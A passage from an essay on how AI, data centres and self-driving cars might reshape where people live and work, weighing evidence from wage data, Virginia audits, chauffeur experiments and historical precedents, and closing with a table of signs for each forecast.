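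ChatGPT probably caused only part of the fall. Compared with 2022, pay in the more exposed neighbourhoods had been about 6.5% higher in 2020 and 2.3% higher in 2021. Neither difference is statistically significant, but if that earlier decline had continued, it would account for about a third of the later fall. The biggest drop, 17.5%, came in 2023, although OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China and Chinese companies opened their own chatbots to the general public only that August. But the estimate hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the government's crackdown on technology firms, the pandemic and the property slump. Advertisements also show what employers offer new staff, not what existing staff earn.

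The result still counts against the simplest forecast of dispersal. If AI had made working near other skilled people unimportant, employers could have started moving jobs exposed to AI to cheaper districts. But two years is a short time for firms to move, since many office leases run longer.

### What data centres do for a place

Data centres bring their neighbours a lot of construction work, few permanent jobs and sometimes a lot of tax revenue. Adler (2026), in *AI May Dramatically Disrupt The American City. Are Urban Planners Ready?*, argues that they provide few economic benefits once they are running, but gives no figures. There is better evidence from Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster. The state legislature's audit commission reported in 2024 that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet employs about 50 people full-time, while about 1,500 people work on building one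 at the peak of construction. By comparison, just one of Henry Ford's village plants, in Northville, employed 350 men.

Tax revenue varies much more. The commission found that data centres supplied between 1% and 31% of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with established data-centre industries. If a data centre pays a county of 10,000 households $20 million a year, the county can spend $2,000 more per household on schools or cut taxes by that much. People might then move there for the better schools or lower taxes rather than for a job in the data centre. The county loses this benefit if it waives the tax to attract the project.

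Data centres also seem to make nearby power generation dirtier. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2025), in *Data, Power and Emissions*, studied 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work, from 2002 to 2022. Carbon dioxide emissions fell by 25% in the average zone, and the estimates imply they would have fallen by 34.3% without any growth in AI. Power plants near data centres relied more on fossil fuels. But the researchers measured AI by counting jobs in 13 computing occupations, including web developers, so they were mostly measuring the growth of computing. They warn that their comparison leaves out nationwide effects, and their data end before companies used large language models widely.

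Hydroelectric dams are the closest comparison to data centres. Dams stopped attracting people and industry once transmission lines could carry their cheap power far away. A data centre's output travels by optical fibre almost anywhere in a fraction of a second, so its customers have even less reason to move near it.

### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car could lengthen commutes by making the time less unpleasant. Suppose driving costs 70 cents a mile for the car and 50 cents for the driver's time. If a passenger who can work or sleep minds the time half as much, the total falls from $1.20 to 95 cents. In the simple model of a city with one centre, the city's area could stay the same if households keep the same lots and nobody moves in, or grow by about 60% if people move in until moving there no longer offers a gain.

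Self-driving cars could also make the centre denser, because they can drop off passengers and park elsewhere. In 2016, the economist Roman Zakharenko modelled both effects for a typical American city. In his model, the city spread out, and land rents rose by about a third in the centre, where offices replaced parking, but fell by about 40% outside it.

Researchers have tested how people might use self-driving cars by giving them chauffeurs. In a 2018 study, Mustapha Harb and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free chauffeur service over a week, and their cars travelled 83% farther. A larger test with 43 households near Sacramento found a 60% increase, more than half of it from trips with no household member in the car. Both figures are likely to be too high, because the drivers were free and people were probably trying out a novelty. The tests were also too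 short for people to move house, so they couldn't measure the effect on where people live.

People whose cars steer themselves under supervision also drive more. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, estimated that Californian owners who used these systems drove nearly 5,000 more miles a year than similar drivers. If all the extra miles came from commuting 250 days a year, each one-way trip would be about ten miles longer. But people who already drive long distances have more reason to buy these cars, and matching drivers by income and home location can't fully correct for that.

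Driverless taxis have given little evidence about commuting so far. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020 and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023, but it didn't offer the public motorway trips until November 2025. An average ride in San Francisco cost about $20 in 2025, so two rides a day over 250 working days would cost $10,000 a year. Longer rides would cost more, so few people will move farther out and commute this way. Privately owned cars that need no supervision would be a much better test.

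The closest comparison to self-driving cars is the interstate highways, but those made trips faster, while self-driving cars only make the time easier to bear. The limit of about an hour each way, which H. G. Wells assumed and most commuters still observe, could therefore rise for the first time. Empty cars would also add to traffic. Traffic tends to use up new road space even when every car needs a driver, so congestion could cancel much of the benefit.

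### If AI remains an assistant

If AI makes office workers more productive but employers still need most of them, wages would rise first in the places with the most office work, which are mainly large cities. Whether people moved there would then depend on housing.

How a productivity gain changes a city depends on how much housing the city can build. Under the framework that Glaeser and Tobio used for the South, a 5% gain in a city that can't build any homes raises incomes by about 6% and house prices by about 21%, while the population stays the same. In a city that can build unlimited homes at a constant cost, the same gain raises the population by 25% and leaves incomes and prices unchanged. San Francisco is much closer to the first case, although it passed a plan in December 2025 to allow denser housing in more of the city.

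How pleasant a place is would matter more if AI also made it easier to work from home. Some remote workers would choose a nicer suburb or smaller city, but anyone with office days would still need to live in the same region as their office.

Office computers since 1980 are the closest precedent, and they suggest that income would become more concentrated in large cities. An important difference is that computers replaced clerks but made scientists and engineers more valuable, while AI can also do part of the scientists' and engineers' work. If AI helps beginners most, as it did in customer support, it could reduce the extra pay for experience that keeps many people in expensive cities.

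### If AI does most computer work

If AI replaced most office workers, cities that sell office work to the rest of the world would lose their main source of income. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models such a city. The city's service firms sell to residents and to clients elsewhere, and buy AI from a supplier outside the region. When a firm replaces a local worker with AI, the worker no longer spends that wage in local shops, and part of the money goes to the supplier's city.

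In the earlier example using Ira Lowry's arithmetic for Pittsburgh, 100,000 jobs serving outside customers supported another 100,000 local jobs and 500,000 residents. At the same ratios, if AI removed 30,000 of the jobs serving outside customers, the city would eventually lose 60,000 jobs in total and 150,000 residents.

The actual loss of people would probably be smaller and slower, because the houses would remain. As prices fell, some residents would stay and newcomers would arrive for the cheap homes. Detroit took thirty years, from 1990 to 2020, to lose nearly 40% of its residents, and many moved only as far as the suburbs. Falling prices would also cut property-tax revenue, which would worsen schools and policing and make the city less pleasant. Adler expects empty downtowns and strained city budgets for similar reasons.

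It is less clear where anyone would go. People move because of differences between places, and the differences in exposure to AI are small. If AI eliminated a quarter of the exposed jobs everywhere, San Jose would lose about 11% of its jobs and Las Vegas about 8%, so an unemployed programmer would gain little by moving. Las Vegas would also get fewer visitors when people who had lost office jobs elsewhere stopped taking holidays.

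Like the cotton picker, advanced AI could replace a large group of workers concentrated in certain places. Displaced farm workers could move to higher-paying factory jobs in the North, but office workers would need similar alternatives, perhaps in construction, care or repair work, which robots can't yet do cheaply. Those jobs are spread roughly in proportion to population, so they would not pull people strongly toward any region.

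Politics could slow these changes. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, found that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024, although Republicans won most counties nationwide. They attribute this to the kinds of jobs there, not to ideology. The governments of the states containing these counties would have strong reasons to protect office jobs, for example by requiring a licensed person to sign off on legal or medical work.

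### If AI and robots do most work

If wages stop differing between places, the usual model of migration loses one of its main parts. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) explains that a city has high wages because firms have a reason to be there. If firms no longer need workers, they can build where land and power are cheap, and people can live somewhere else. Goff deliberately leaves this case out of his forecast, though he calls it an interesting thought experiment.

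House prices would then mostly reflect how much people like a place. If everyone had the same income and spent 30% of it on housing, people would pay about a third more for housing in a place they considered 10% better to live in. Robots could make buildings cheap, but coastal land would still be limited, and zoning laws could still keep people out.

Family would probably keep many people where they are. In 2015 the New York Times estimated from survey data that the typical American adult lived 18 miles from their mother. This is partly because families often share a local labour market, but retired people also move only about half as often as the average American. Retirees who do move often choose warm places or move closer to their children. Friends, churches, language and home ownership would matter too, as would the wish to be around other people, which Wells expected to keep city centres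 alive.

Where people live could depend as much on the source of their income as on their tastes. Suppose the federal government paid every adult $40,000 a year. The average asking rent around San Francisco is about $55,000 a year, so someone with no other income could not live there alone. In a town where rent is $1,000 a month, they would have $28,000 left after rent. Equal payments would therefore push people without savings toward cheap places, while owners of AI companies and land would stay in expensive ones.

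Payments by states or countries would tie people to wherever they qualified. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. The dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, which is too little to draw many people to a remote, cold state, but a payment twenty times as large might. In 1982 the Supreme Court stopped Alaska from paying more to people who had lived there longer, so an American state would find it hard to reserve generous payments for existing residents. Countries can close their borders, which would make citizenship the most valuable thing a country offers.

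Retirees are the closest comparison for people who no longer need to work. Air conditioning made hot places comfortable for them, but Biddle found little evidence that it drew more elderly people to the places where it helped most. This is a reason to doubt that everyone would move somewhere warm. However, a 25-year-old who never expects to need a job doesn't have a retiree's savings, pension or lifelong local friends, and there is no large group of such people to study.

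### How quickly people could move

AI is spreading much faster than the technologies in these comparisons. The share of American employees who use it at work doubled from 20% to 40% in two years, according to a September 2025 report by Anthropic. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from under 5% of factory power to more than half. Using a chatbot at work is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory, but reorganising around AI should also be quicker because it needs fewer new buildings.

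People and housing can't adjust as quickly as AI might advance. American builders add only about 1% to the housing stock each year, so even a decade of building entirely where people wanted to move would house only about a tenth of the country. An economy could go from using AI as an assistant to having it do most computer work before people had finished responding to the first change. A family that bought a house near San Francisco for an AI job might still owe most of its mortgage when the job disappeared. Models that assume people have fully adjusted would overstate early movement, and might predict a settlement pattern that never has time to form.

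Each forecast still has signs that would count for or against it:

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI weakens big cities | β falls by 0.01 or more by 2035, most in industries that use AI heavily | β holds steady or rises |
| AI companies draw people to a few cities | The Bay Area's population outgrows the country's for several years | Rents rise but the population doesn't |
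| Cities that depend on office work shrink | House prices in San Jose and New York fall for years relative to Las Vegas and Toledo | Prices there hold up while office jobs disappear |
| Data centres revive rural counties | Ten years after opening, permanent jobs have grown faster than in similar counties | Only tax revenue has grown |
| Self-driving cars lengthen commutes | Buyers of cars that need no supervision move farther out than similar households | They live where they would have lived anyway |
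| Work stops deciding where people live | Fewer people under 60 tell the Census Bureau that they moved for a job, and house prices stop following local wages | Young people still move to high-wage cities |

House prices will probably change first, because buyers pay for what they expect a place to become. Prices also respond to interest rates and building rules, so comparing them between cities is more informative than watching one city. Population figures are easier to interpret but come later, and by the time they show a clear trend, builders will already have built many of the houses.
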